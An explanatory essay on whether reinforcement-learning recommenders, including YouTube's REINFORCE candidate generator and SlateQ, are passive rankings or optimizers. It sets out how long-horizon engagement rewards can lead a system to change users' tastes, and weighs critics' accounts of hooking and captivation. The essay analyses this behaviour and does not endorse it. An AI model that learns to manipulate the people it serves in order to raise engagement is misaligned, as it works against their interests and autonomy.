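# Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning: passive rankings or goal-directed optimizers?

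## What does a recommender do, and what does reinforcement learning change?

A recommender system is software that selects which items to show each user of a service, such as videos on YouTube, posts on X, songs, products, or news stories. Services with large catalogues depend on these systems because nobody can browse everything. The classic technique, collaborative filtering, uses users' feedback on some items (ratings, purchases, clicks) to estimate how each user would respond to items they haven't seen. Newer systems use neural networks and far more data, but recommenders are still usually described as sorting items by predicted interest. YouTube's public explanation of its own system, for example, speaks of "helping people find the videos they want to watch".

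Since about 2018, some services have trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which choices bring the most reward over time, not just immediately. *SLATEQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues) traces earlier attempts to 2005, but those handled only hundreds of items and a few thousand users. The change matters because what a person watches today may alter what she wants tomorrow. If training rewards a recommender for tomorrow's viewing as well as today's, it can also reward the recommender for changing what she wants.

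### One page load

When a viewer opens the homepage of a video site, the server gathers its data on her recent views, likes and subscriptions, along with her device and the time of day. It then narrows the catalogue in stages to a screenful of videos.

The first stage is candidate generation. Google's online course on recommendation systems describes a generator at YouTube that cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Production systems often have only tens of milliseconds, according to Ie and colleagues, so the computation has to be crude. The published code of X's For You feed (X, 2026) documents a common design. One neural network turns the user and her history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for every post. The candidates are the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. A site can run several generators side by side, and X also takes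 candidates from the accounts the user follows. A poor candidate does little harm because later stages can discard it, but they can't recover a good one that every generator missed.

A ranking model then scores the candidates. With so few items left, it can afford a larger network and more detail about each pairing of viewer and video. What it predicts is a matter of design. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a ranker that predicted expected watch time instead of the probability of a click. X's model estimates probabilities for fifteen responses, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report, and a separate component combines them:

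score = Σ (weight × probability of the response)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The neural network only estimates how likely each response is. X sets the weights, which determine how much a reply counts relative to a repost.

Re-ranking then makes the final adjustments. Google's course mentions removing items the user explicitly disliked and boosting fresh ones. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization among the aims of this stage, so a business can move an item up or down for reasons unrelated to the viewer's predicted interest. X lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise fill the feed, and filters out spam and gore after selection.

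About ten videos reach the screen. Researchers call the set shown at one time a slate. The site logs the slate, which video the viewer clicked, how long she watched, and which videos she scrolled past. These logs become training data, often quickly. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) trained a YouTube candidate generator continuously on new events, with a lag of less than 24 hours. A viewer who returns the next evening may therefore get recommendations from a model already trained on her last visit.

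This sequence of stages has been the industry's common design for about a decade, according to *TGR* (2026), a technical report from Tencent. Tencent and several other companies are now replacing parts of it with generative models, but the cycle of showing, logging and retraining remains.

### Why the logs make a feedback loop

The logs contain responses only to videos the site showed, so they hold no evidence that anyone would have liked a video that never appeared. The evidence about videos that did appear is also biased. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) lists selection biases in user feedback among the difficulties of ranking on a large video site. It gives the example of a viewer who may have clicked a video because it was at the top, not because she liked it best. The next model then learns from that click that the video belongs at the top.

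Chen and colleagues simulated the consequences in a deliberately simple setting. Ten items carry rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system shows item 1, the worst, ten times as often as item 10, the best, with the rest in between. A new system learns from those logs without correcting for the skew. According to the paper's formula, it ends up showing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its past exposure. Item 10 has ten times the reward of item 1 but a tenth of the exposure, so the new system shows each of them about once in 22 recommendations and shows every item in between more often. If the old system had shown only item 1, the new one would have kept showing only item 1 indefinitely. Chen and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" phenomenon, and they reduce it by weighting each logged event according to how likely the old system was to produce it.

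The feedback loop can also work by changing the viewer's tastes. Suppose a site shows someone many chess videos, and she comes to like chess more. Her additional clicks on chess videos are sincere, and a model that predicts them is correct. Reweighting the logs doesn't help here, because the data contain no error to remove; the earlier recommendations changed her actual preferences. Whether and how much this happens to real people is an empirical question, but it could happen with any recommender that learns from its own users, however engineers train it.

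### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

The three main ways of training differ in what counts as success.

In supervised learning, training adjusts the model to predict the response that followed each logged case (this viewer, this video, this time of day). Other code then chooses items by sorting them according to these predictions. X's scoring formula works this way. Ie and colleagues call this approach myopic prediction because the model estimates only the immediate response to an item, and they describe it as the main focus of practical recommenders when they wrote.

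A contextual bandit makes choices and learns from their results. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of machines can learn how well each one pays only by playing it. A bandit recommender likewise has to explore, sometimes showing an item of uncertain appeal to learn how users respond. Upper Confidence Bound, a standard algorithm, does this by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of any item with little data. Chen and colleagues note that bandit methods have succeeded in news recommendation and display advertising. Exploration supplies some of the data missing from the logs, but the algorithm still seeks only the best immediate reward for the current user. If that user returns in a different mood, the algorithm treats the mood as a new context that its earlier recommendations did not affect.

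Reinforcement learning drops that last assumption. Its standard formal model, the Markov decision process, has these parts:

| Term | Meaning | On a video site |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation at the moment of choice | What the system holds about the viewer: history, interests, context |
| Action | What the system can do | Show a given video or slate |
| Transition | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | How the viewer's history and interests stand after she has seen the slate |
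| Reward | The number that training tries to increase | Minutes watched |
| Discount factor (γ) | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count | How much tomorrow's minutes are worth today |
| Policy | A rule that maps states to actions | The rule for what to show to whom |

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

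where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. With γ = 1 a minute next week counts as much as a minute now. With γ = 0 everything after the first term vanishes, and Ie and colleagues point out that a myopic model is exactly this case. The sum can also stop after a fixed number of steps, the horizon.

The long-term value of showing a video is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the state in which the viewer ends up. A myopic system uses only the immediate reward. Reinforcement learning adds the second term, so a video can also get credit for the state it leaves the viewer in.

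Much of this is harmless or even beneficial. Ie and colleagues give the example of probing a user's interests with a slightly risky suggestion. It may lose a few minutes of viewing today, but it can teach the system something that improves every later slate. The problem is that the formalism treats learning about a viewer and altering her in the same way, because both change the state and the later minutes count towards the value of the action in either case.

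### Two videos

For example, suppose a recommender has three steps and can show a viewer one of two videos. Video A yields 6 minutes of watching and doesn't change her taste. Video B yields 4 minutes but narrows her taste, and afterwards every video that matches the narrower taste yields 8 minutes.

| Choice at the start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum with γ = 1 | Sum with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
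| A, and A again after that | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 10.5 |
| B, then matching videos | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 10 |

A supervised model predicts 6 minutes for A and 4 for B, so A is ranked first. A bandit occasionally tries B, records 4 minutes, and returns to A. If one of those trials narrows a viewer's taste, the bandit will then show her matching videos at 8 minutes each. Viewers can therefore drift into the narrow state under a bandit too, but B gets no credit for the change. An optimizer that counts all three steps equally picks B first, because B followed by two matching videos totals 20 minutes, while showing A three times totals 18. Delaying B by one step, with A first and a matching video last, also totals 18.

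With a discount factor of 0.5 the later minutes shrink, and A wins by 10.5 to 10. The switch comes where the two sums are equal:

6 + 6γ + 6γ² = 4 + 8γ + 8γ²

This reduces to γ² + γ = 1, which gives γ ≈ 0.62. The optimizer narrows the viewer's taste only when γ is above that value. The length of the horizon also matters. Over two steps, B can at best tie with A, at 12 minutes each with no discounting, while over an unlimited number of steps, B wins whenever γ exceeds 0.5. An engineer may choose these settings for statistical stability, but they also determine whether the optimizer gains by changing the viewer's taste.

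Nobody in this example intends to narrow anyone's taste. The reward is minutes watched, and the code need not mention taste or the system have a concept of a narrow viewer. Training only has to assign a value of 20 to B and 18 to A. The incentive comes from the reward, the horizon and the way viewers respond, so it exists whether or not a given system ever learns to exploit it.

The 8 minutes, however, are an assumption. Real viewers might tire of a narrow range of content and leave, and the same optimizer with the same reward would then learn to avoid B. The effect might also be real but too small to detect in noisy logs, or too slow to appear within the horizon.

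Steering also doesn't have to make things worse. Ie and colleagues built a simulation in which topics differ in average quality and each document a user reads shifts her interest in its topic, usually upwards. Satisfying documents use up her time more slowly, so sessions last longer. A long-horizon recommender can therefore gain by moving users towards better topics. With the same method of filling the slate, reinforcement learning brought an average return of 173.8 per session, against 166.3 for the myopic system, and the average quality score of what users consumed rose from −0.55 to −0.34. These results don't show how much of the gain came from changing users' interests and how much from simply picking better documents. As with video B, the system can gain by changing the user, and most people would welcome the change in this case because the designers had made higher quality increase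 the system's return.

The arithmetic shows that a recommender trained on long-term engagement can score higher by changing the people it serves, but this doesn't settle how to describe such a system. One can still call it a ranking, since it shows users a sorted list. One can also call it goal-directed, meaning that the pursuit of an outcome explains and predicts its behaviour well, though the formal tests for this differ. The question is whether the recommenders that companies have actually trained by reinforcement learning are passive rankings of what people already want or optimizers that pursue engagement over time, if necessary by changing what people want.

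## How did critics of algorithmic power describe recommenders?

Critics of algorithmic power described recommenders mainly as rankings that determine who gets seen, classifiers that determine what sort of person a user is, and traps that keep people on a service. These critics were sociologists, media scholars and anthropologists in a field often called critical algorithm studies. They studied how software that selects what people see affects culture, public debate and people's sense of themselves, and they began years before YouTube's engineers published an account of training a recommender by reinforcement learning.

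Critics of algorithmic power wrote a great deal about feedback, the shaping of users and commercial motives, but little about what a recommender's training rewards or over how long a period. The charge that they treated recommenders as passive tools, and so overlooked optimizers that gain by changing their users, is therefore about half right.

### Rankings that decide who gets seen

Gillespie's 2014 essay *The Relevance of Algorithms* set out an agenda for studying "public relevance algorithms", his term for the search engines, recommenders, social feeds and trending lists that select what counts as relevant. He defined an algorithm broadly, as an encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output by specified calculations. Taken alone, that definition, which would also cover a navigator's written instructions, makes a recommender sound like a list of steps to follow.

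Three of Gillespie's six lines of inquiry concern loops between the software and the people who use it. Providers try to know and predict their users, and their conclusions have consequences. Users reshape their habits to suit the algorithms they depend on. When a site calculates what is "trending", it shows the public a picture of itself, which can change how the public sees itself. The other three lines concern what gets into the index, how a provider judges relevance, and why people take a technical procedure to be impartial. Gillespie worried most about authority, and thought the turn to algorithms was as momentous as earlier reliance on credentialed experts, the scientific method or the word of God.

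Bucher (2012), in *Want to be on the top?*, examined one such ranking closely: EdgeRank, the algorithm that then ordered Facebook's News Feed. Facebook treated each photo or status update as an object, and each interaction with it, such as a like or a comment, as an "edge". The known part of the formula multiplied three numbers for each edge:

edge score = affinity × weight × time decay

Affinity measured how much the viewer interacted with the person who posted the item. Weight depended on the kind of interaction, and a comment probably counted for more than a like. Time decay lowered the score of older edges.

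At the time, Facebook offered a selected feed, Top News, and a supposedly complete one, Most Recent. For two months in 2011, Bucher took screenshots of Top News on her own profile and counted the posts in each feed. On one day in April, Most Recent held 280 stories and Top News 45 for the same period, a ratio of 16 per cent. Some of the 45 were stories Facebook had composed, of the form "X commented on Y's photo". Excluding these, she estimated a friend's chance of reaching Top News at about 12 per cent, though it rose to between 40 and 50 per cent for stories less than three hours old. In another sample, of 42 posts, only three were posts from friends that had no likes or comments.

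This was one person's profile, as Bucher acknowledges. The counts also don't show whether a story reached Top News because friends commented on it, or friends commented because they saw it there. Bucher thought this circularity was built into the system, because people can like only what they can see, and each like raises the affinity that makes the same friend's next post visible.

Michel Foucault had used the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, to explain how people come to police themselves. Bucher's larger argument was that Facebook reverses this pressure, because its users fear not being seen. The feed rewards participation with visibility, so people who want an audience learn to participate. She also expected the weights to follow Facebook's commercial interests. If the company wanted to promote a new feature, interactions with that feature would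 probably rank higher. She inferred this without access to the weights.

The ranking Bucher described therefore changes people and serves a purpose. She also called it adaptable, but mostly because its output depends on what users do. The formula doesn't search for better ways to keep people on Facebook. If the company wants a different result, somebody has to change a weight. *Playing the visibility game* (Cotter, 2019), a study of Instagram influencers, continued this line of work and focused more on users, who study the ranking and tailor their behavior to it. Cotter concluded that algorithms structure what users do without determining it unilaterally.

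Rieder, Matamoros-Fernández and Coromina (2018), in *From ranking algorithms to 'ranking cultures'*, moved further from the idea of a fixed formula. They attributed YouTube's search rankings to "ranking cultures", continuing processes in which users, video makers and the platform jointly determine what becomes visible. Every day for 44 days in the summer of 2016, they tracked the top 20 videos for seven contested queries, including Trump, Syria and Gamergate. Some rankings stayed stable, some changed with the news, and some combined the two patterns. Rank didn't follow popularity counts in any simple way, and videos native to YouTube, which often thrive on controversy, systematically got more exposure than videos from mainstream outlets.

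Their account of the platform's role in this resembles a description of machine learning. They wrote that such systems constantly test their parameters against a desired outcome and adapt them to what users do. An algorithm could, for example, predict that a new video will succeed, rank it high, and demote it quickly if it fails. A bandit algorithm works similarly, trying an uncertain item and learning from the response. But the example is hypothetical, and the study concerns search, where the viewer has typed a query, rather than recommendations.

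Rieder and colleagues did not investigate which outcome YouTube was testing for. They considered reverse engineering unworkable in such a system, and described ranking patterns without isolating their causes. That was a reasonable choice for outsiders, but a daily list of results can't show whether a system optimizes for the next click or next month's viewing.

Later work cast doubt on the 2018 rankings themselves. *Forgetful by design?* (Rieder, Padilla and Coromina, 2025) audited the search function of YouTube's data interface for outside programs, which had supplied the 2018 data. Weekly searches on eleven queries over six months revealed major problems of completeness, representativeness, consistency and bias. Some of the movement in the 2018 rankings may therefore have come from the interface rather than from what viewers saw, although the earlier team had compared some of its lists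 with browser results and found only small differences. Padilla, Coromina and Prado also complicate the finding about mainstream outlets. They used the same kind of access to follow four keywords for 60 days. Public media made up only 3.7 per cent of the channels and ranked no higher than others, but YouTube selected proportionally more of their videos than it did from other sources.

### Categories that decide who is looking

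A personalized ranking needs some estimate of the person it is for. In *A New Algorithmic Identity*, Cheney-Lippold (2011) studied how marketing and web analytics companies make such estimates by tracking people across the web and inferring categories of identity from their browsing. For example, a company might class a visitor as a woman because her browsing history resembles those of other visitors it has classed as women. She doesn't have to tell the company anything, and the label may change if her browsing changes. The Society Pages, a sociology site, contrasted this with older social identities, which start from visible features of the body.

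Foucault used the term biopolitics for the government of whole populations through matters such as birth rates and public health. Cheney-Lippold called the online version "soft biopolitics", which exercises power by constructing the categories themselves from statistics and surveillance. He treated inference as a mode of control because the inferred category, whether or not it is true, structures what a person then encounters online. Gandy (2018), reviewing Cheney-Lippold's later book *We Are Data*, notes that its chapter on categories begins with an extreme case, in which drones target a group of people because an algorithm has classed them as terrorists.

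In reinforcement learning terms, Cheney-Lippold was describing the state, meaning the information the system has about the user. An embedding does a similar job in a modern recommender, usually without a readable label. His account helps explain how a site comes to treat someone as a chess fan, and why that treatment might help make her one. But it doesn't cover actions chosen for their later effect on the state. A recommender with a long horizon can gain by turning users into chess fans, as well as by finding existing fans the way a marketer of chess sets would.

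### Traps that keep people on a service

Seaver (2018), in *Captivating algorithms*, got closer to the question of purpose by asking the people who built recommenders what the systems were for. The anthropologist did fieldwork with developers of music recommenders across the United States between 2011 and 2016. One of them, whom he calls Mike, was chief scientist at a personalized radio company he calls Willow. Mike had once been the only person working on the algorithm, but by the time they talked he was running "teams of teams" and dozens of sub-algorithms. Each sub-algorithm handled a different signal, such as the sound of a song or how often a listener clicked, and a master algorithm combined their outputs to pick the next song.

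Willow tailored its choices to established listeners. It distinguished people who wanted music close to their original request from those who wanted to explore, and it interpreted a skipped song differently depending on how often the listener skipped. New listeners had no history to work from, so for the first week Willow played them hits they were sure to love. Mike said his aim was "just trying to get you hooked." He also said that his job was to make sure the music was awesome, and Seaver saw no sign that he felt any tension between these goals.

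Developers commonly spoke of hooking, retaining and capturing users, language that Seaver traces partly to behaviourist psychology. B. F. Skinner's pigeons pressed a lever incessantly when it released food only some of the time. Popular business books applied this finding to software, including Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), which advised companies to build habits in their users. Eyal had spent time at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, which B. J. Fogg founded in 1998 to study "captology", a name formed from "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg defined persuasion as noncoercive, which gave the industry the ethical defence that Facebook might persuade people but couldn't force them.

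Recommenders had not started out this way. In the mid-1990s their developers presented them as aids for people facing too many messages, films or records. The standard measure of success became root mean square error, or RMSE, which compares the ratings a system predicts with the ratings users give:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

If a system predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars and the user gives 5, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and the RMSE is √(5/3), or about 1.3. A perfect predictor scores 0. RMSE does not measure whether the user comes back.

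This approach peaked in 2009, near its end, when Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that had cut its RMSE by 10 per cent. Netflix never put the winning algorithm into service, because it was unwieldy and because the company had meanwhile moved from posting DVDs to streaming films to subscribers it needed to keep. Researchers were also losing faith in RMSE. People gave the same item different ratings on different occasions, which limited how accurately anyone could predict them, and surveys found that beyond a certain point better accuracy didn't make users more satisfied. At a 2014 conference on recommender systems, Seaver watched Netflix's head of algorithm engineering show a slide with "RMSE" crossed out in enormous letters.

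Measures that Seaver calls captivation metrics replaced it. They track how many people use a service in a day or a month and how long each session lasts (the "dwell time"). The data came from streaming services, which logged every skip, pause and repeat, and developers came to trust these traces more than the ratings people gave deliberately. They also came to interpret continued use as a sign of satisfaction, which eased a conflict inside the companies between engineers who wanted to help users and managers who wanted to keep them.

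However, a number on an office dashboard isn't the same thing as a training reward. Willow may have trained its models only to predict likes and skips while its staff kept whichever version of the service held listeners longest. Mike boasted that the company had measured every change for its "listening and retentive impact". A company that works like this is optimizing for retention over time even if each of its models is myopic. Its staff use tests to select for long-term results, which reinforcement learning can do during training. Seaver's evidence shows that the company optimized for the long term, but he doesn't analyse the models' objectives, so we can't tell whether any of the models did too.

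Seaver's evidence also concerns developers' intentions and metrics, so it doesn't show whether those who talked of hooking listeners succeeded. In Reimagining the Internet's *Slaps Roof of Algorithm*, a podcast interview about his 2022 book *Computing Taste*, he recalled that ten years earlier people would have laughed at the idea that a music recommender knew their taste, and that many developers thought of their systems as neat gadgets. They checked most changes by typing in an artist they liked and seeing whether the results made sense. He guessed that they did this a hundred times for every test with users.

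### Who holds the purpose in a trap?

Seaver took the developers' metaphor literally and turned to the anthropology of hunting. In 1900 Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian, published a survey of the animal traps of indigenous American peoples. He defined a trap as an invention for "inducing animals to commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". By this definition, the animal takes part in its own capture. A deadfall, for example, works only if the bear crawls between the logs and pulls the trigger. The hunter therefore has to know what each species eats, likes and fears, and build that knowledge into the trap. Mason described the hunter's thought as locked up in the trap's parts, ready to act at a touch.

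In 1996, the anthropologist Alfred Gell described a trap as a "nexus of intentionalities", containing a scenario that binds hunter and prey together over time. He thought artworks could capture viewers in a comparable way. Seaver uses "captivation" to cover both kinds of capture. He argues against focusing on Fogg's distinction between persuasion and coercion, since most devices of this sort work somewhere between the two.

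In Mason's account, a trap's purpose comes from the hunter but stays in the trap after he leaves. A deadfall will still drop on a bear even if the hunter has died. It makes sense to say that the trap is for catching bears, and describing it only as logs and levers would leave out why it is shaped that way. But the trap can't improve itself, so if bears learn to avoid it, someone has to design another.

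Willow's service falls between this and a system that learns its own strategy. People who knew what most listeners enjoy chose hits as the bait for newcomers. For established listeners, the service used data to personalize recommendations, and no engineer picked the songs that would keep a particular person listening. Reinforcement learning can go further. If engineers specify only the reward, such as minutes watched over a long period, training can find the bait, including bait that nobody at the company would have thought of. Mason's hunter has to study the animal before he builds the trap, whereas much of the studying for a learned policy happens during training, and the engineers may never find out what the policy learned.

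In that case, the company sets the goal of retention, but the recommender learns through training how to achieve it, so its purpose does not come entirely from the company. Whether that is enough to call the goal the recommender's own depends on the test of goal-directedness one applies.

Seaver later described a different kind of trap. Pleasants (2024), in *The Humans and Algorithms of Music Recommendation*, reports that Seaver's *Computing Taste* compares recommenders to "pastoral enclosure", in which herders keep animals alive and increase their numbers by managing their environment. In this comparison, the developer coaxes listeners to stay. Doing this well requires a model of different listeners, because some are happy with familiar songs and others want to find new ones.

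Herding is a better comparison for long-term engagement than a deadfall trap, which yields only the bear it catches. A herder depends on his animals every year, so he has to weigh what he takes today against their condition tomorrow. The same trade-off applies to a recommender with a long horizon, and it can favour restraint as well as exploitation.

Seaver had already extended the idea of the trap to whole landscapes in his 2018 article. Kalahari hunters plant bushes that steer game towards their snares, and he called infrastructure "a trap in slow motion". Recommenders had spread from one corner of the page to everything on it, including the artwork used to advertise each film on Netflix. In the interview he dated much of the harm to this change. The early systems were one of several ways to find music, and few people designed even the later ones to be the only way.

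### Were these portraits passive?

Few critics in this literature believed that a recommender could be passive, in the sense of leaving its users unchanged. Bucher described a feed that teaches people to participate, and Cheney-Lippold described categories that control what people encounter. In *If... Then*, Bucher (2018) wrote that platforms help to shape the worlds they claim only to represent. Seaver even suggested in his interview that recommenders invent the taste they are supposed to measure. He added that this isn't bad in itself, because record shops shaped taste too.

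Some critics explicitly described active and adaptive steering. The Hedgehog Review (2015) reported that Julie Cohen, a Georgetown law professor, had warned of "modulation", in which advertisers, media executives, political consultants and intelligence agents use opaque algorithms to monitor and manipulate behaviour. It also described the cultural critic Rob Horning's series of essays on feedback loops between surveillance and computation. In Horning's account, the interventions readjust themselves and direct behaviour and thought into ever narrower channels. A recommender that narrows viewers' tastes because viewers with narrow tastes watch more would fit that description well.

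The charge has more force if "passive" means that a system has no strategy of its own that training selected for its later results. Suppose two feeds favour posts with many comments. In one, an engineer set a high weight on comments because managers wanted more conversation. In the other, training produced the preference because such posts brought people back the following month. Screenshots like Bucher's would look the same for both. But if long comment threads began to drive people away, the second feed would drop them after retraining, while the first would keep showing them until somebody changed the weight.

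The critics leave out time horizons for a similar reason. Seaver groups dwell time with monthly active users because both measure retention, and the difference hardly matters to his argument, but it matters a great deal when either is used as a training reward. A recommender rewarded for the length of the current session gains nothing from a change in a user's taste that increases use next week, while one rewarded for activity over a month may gain a lot. Similarly, the narrowing channels Horning describes could come from a policy that gets more reward by narrowing them, or from a myopic model retrained on its own skewed logs, and the two call for different remedies.

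The critics left out learned long-term strategies partly because of when they did their research. Bucher's screenshots are from 2011, and both Seaver's fieldwork and the YouTube search data end in 2016. The main systems in practical use in those years predicted immediate responses, so descriptions without such strategies were largely accurate at the time. The critics also had limited access. Companies kept their objectives private, and Seaver has said that their lawyers were reluctant to let him in at all.

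### The critics' reply

Many critics deliberately avoided talking about algorithms as having goals. Gillespie warned against putting technology "in the explanatory driver's seat" and wanted sociologists to uncover the human and institutional choices behind it. *Algorithms and Automation*, an anthropological introduction to the subject, takes up his point that an algorithm outside a wider social system is inert. It quotes a developer in Moscow who compared algorithms to bakeries, because a bakery closes without customers and an algorithm needs somebody to find problems for it to solve.

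The political part of the reply is that talking about what an algorithm wants excuses the company that runs it. The Society Pages (2015) made this argument when Facebook's researchers published a study in *Science* of the political news that people encountered on the site. It complained that companies present the workings of their sites as almost natural, as if they were only giving users what they want, and so play down their own part in structuring what happens. Saying "the algorithm wanted engagement" would excuse a company in the same way. Pleasants finds a similar emphasis in Seaver's book, which draws attention to the people who manage and maintain a recommender every day as well as those who first designed it. In the interview, Seaver was relieved that scholars had mostly stopped treating algorithms as a non-human intelligence, though he suspected the habit had merely moved on to AI.

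The reply is hard to fault as an account of responsibility. People at the company choose minutes watched as the reward, set the discount factor, and decide whether to keep using a policy after seeing its results. They are still responsible for what the policy recommends, even if it is goal-directed.

The reply is less complete as a guide to research. Seaver's interviews are very good evidence of what developers were trying to do, but interviews can't reveal a strategy that a model learned in training and no developer noticed. Suppose Willow had rewarded a model for listening time over six months, and the model had learned to gradually move people from albums to endless background music. Mike could have described his aims honestly without ever mentioning it. To find such a strategy, someone would have to examine what the model's training rewarded, over what time horizon, and how the model's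 choices changed when the reward changed.

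## How did YouTube train a recommender by reinforcement learning?

Google's engineers published how training rewarded one YouTube recommender and over how many hours, which critics couldn't learn from screenshots or interviews. Chen and colleagues described a candidate generator that YouTube was running in production. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gave the full account of SlateQ, a method that YouTube tried in its ranking model for three weeks. The production system counted rewards over only a few hours, and its published tests don't show what difference that horizon made. The SlateQ test did compare a longer horizon with a myopic system, and engagement rose under the longer horizon.

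### From a viewing history to a choice of videos

The production system is named after REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. The main alternative, Q-learning, estimates the long-term value of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Chen and colleagues preferred REINFORCE because value-based methods tend to become unstable when the estimates come from a neural network.

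The policy starts from the viewer's history. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, goes through the videos she has watched and keeps a running summary of her as a list of numbers. This list is the user state. After each video the network updates it:

new state = z × tanh(old state) + i × tanh(W × video)

Here "video" is the embedding of what she just watched, W is a grid of learned weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. At every step, the network computes new values between 0 and 1 for z and i, which set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new video to add. The calculation also uses the page, the device and the time. If someone who has watched cookery for months starts on chess, her state moves some way towards chess. Videos that the site recommended but she ignored don't change the state, because Chen and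 colleagues assume she probably didn't notice them.

The policy then compares her state with a second embedding of each video, millions in all, and turns the match scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a | s) = exp(s·vₐ / T) / Σ exp(s·v_b / T)

The left side is the probability of choosing video a for a viewer in state s. The match score is s·vₐ, and the sum runs over every video b. If three videos score 2, 1 and 0 and the temperature T is 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Raising T to 2 flattens them to about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. Computing the sum over millions of videos takes too long, so training estimates it from a sample. The live system runs a fast search for the best matches and calculates probabilities only for those.

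### How later viewing changes the policy

For each video the viewer watched, training adds up the rewards from that moment on, with later ones discounted, to get a total R. It then nudges the network's parameters in the direction

R × ∇ log π(a | s)

The second factor is the direction that most increases the (log) probability of choosing that video for a viewer in that state. R scales the step in that direction. Suppose the reward were minutes watched, with no discounting. One viewer watches a ten-minute chess lesson and stays for another 50 minutes, so R is 60. Another watches a ten-minute concert clip and leaves, so R is 10. The lesson gets six times the weight of the clip, although a model trained on the immediate response would weight them equally.

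The lesson may not have caused the extra 50 minutes. Perhaps the first viewer had a free evening. A single log isn't enough to rule this out, so the method relies on averaging over huge numbers of viewers in similar states.

Chen and colleagues don't publish the exact reward, but they write that it reflects "different user activities" and that a video the viewer doesn't click earns zero. They give the horizon as 4 to 10 hours. A long evening on the site therefore counts in full or nearly so, and a second visit later the same day might too, but the recommender gets no credit for a habit that brings someone back the next week. They say they discount later rewards for a statistical reason, to reduce noise in the training signal.

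The training looks a lot like supervised learning. Only videos with a non-zero reward contribute to the policy's update, and Chen and colleagues describe the result as a weighted softmax. An ordinary model that predicts the next video a person will watch could use the same formula with equal weights. The live system computes a state, looks up matching videos and passes them on, without simulating the viewer's future behavior or comparing plans. Hours of later viewing affect its choices only through the weights given to examples in training, but the effect can be large. Two networks with the same design could recommend quite different videos if one learned from clicks and the other from hours of later viewing.

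### Learning from other recommenders' choices

Textbook REINFORCE learns from choices that the current policy made, but YouTube couldn't supply such data. Its data arrived in batches covering several hours, training changed the policy many times between releases, and most of the logs recorded other recommenders' choices. Learning from such logs without correction produces the "rich get richer" effect.

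The remedy is to multiply each logged event by an importance weight, π/β, where π is the probability that the new policy would choose the video and β is the probability that the old systems chose it. If the new policy would pick a video 2 per cent of the time and the old systems picked it 0.5 per cent of the time, the event gets a weight of 4. If those probabilities are reversed, it gets a weight of a quarter.

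The engineers couldn't record β directly because they didn't control many of the recommenders, some of which always made the same choice in the same situation. So they trained a second softmax, on the same user state, to estimate how often the mixture of systems chose each video. They prevented training it from altering the user state, so that it wouldn't interfere with the main policy.

An exact correction would need more than π/β for the present choice. It would multiply that ratio by two other quantities:

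- how often the new policy brings viewers into this state, divided by how often the old systems did
- the product of the π/β ratios for every later choice

Products of ratios can grow quickly. Twenty ratios of 2 multiply to about a million, so a few unusual histories could dominate the estimate. Chen and colleagues drop the ratios for earlier and later choices and keep only the ratio for the present one. This makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased, because it takes viewers' states as the old systems left them and values each later step as if the old systems went on choosing. They cite a proof that the resulting loss is bounded by how far the new policy departs from the old one.

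This approximation affects whether training can discover a strategy of changing people. In the earlier example, video B yields 4 minutes and narrows a viewer's taste, while video A yields 6 and leaves her taste unchanged. Assume that a viewer with the narrower taste still watches A for 6 minutes. If the old system showed her A twice after B, B's total in the logs is 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 minutes, less than A's 18. B reaches its total of 20 only in logs from a system that already follows it with matching videos. One round of training therefore can't find the whole strategy. Several rounds could, because the system can first learn that viewers with narrow tastes like narrow videos, then learn from the new logs that B leads to more viewing over the evening. The matching videos could even come from another recommender on the site.

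Even a single ratio can be very large when the old systems almost never chose a video. YouTube capped it at e³, about 20. Raising the cap to e⁵, about 148, cut watch time by 0.52 per cent in a live test. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model with the higher cap may have overfitted to a few logged choices that happened to earn high rewards.

### Choosing a page of videos

The standard method also has a defect on a site that shows many videos at once, because it concentrates on finding the single best one. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a system that had to recommend two of ten items. One item earned a reward of 10, another earned 9, and the rest earned 1 each. With the standard correction, the system put nearly all its probability on the best item and no longer distinguished the second-best from the eight poor ones.

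To fix this, they suppose that the system draws K times from the policy and removes duplicates. A video with probability π on each draw then appears somewhere in the set with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training should raise this chance of appearing, and the derivative with respect to π gives an extra multiplier for each update:

K(1 − π)^(K−1)

For YouTube's setting of K = 16, the formula works out as follows.

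| Probability on one draw | Chance of appearing in the set | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 0.0005 |

Training strongly increases the probability of a good video that rarely appears, but almost stops increasing it once the video is nearly certain to appear. This leaves some probability for the next-best videos. The derivation assumes that a viewer interacts with at most one video in the set and that a video's return doesn't depend on the other videos shown with it.

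The system also has to explore. It finds a large group of videos that suit the viewer fairly well, always returns the few most probable, and fills the remaining places by sampling from the rest of the group. Chen and colleagues rule out the simplest method, showing random videos to some viewers, because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations on YouTube.

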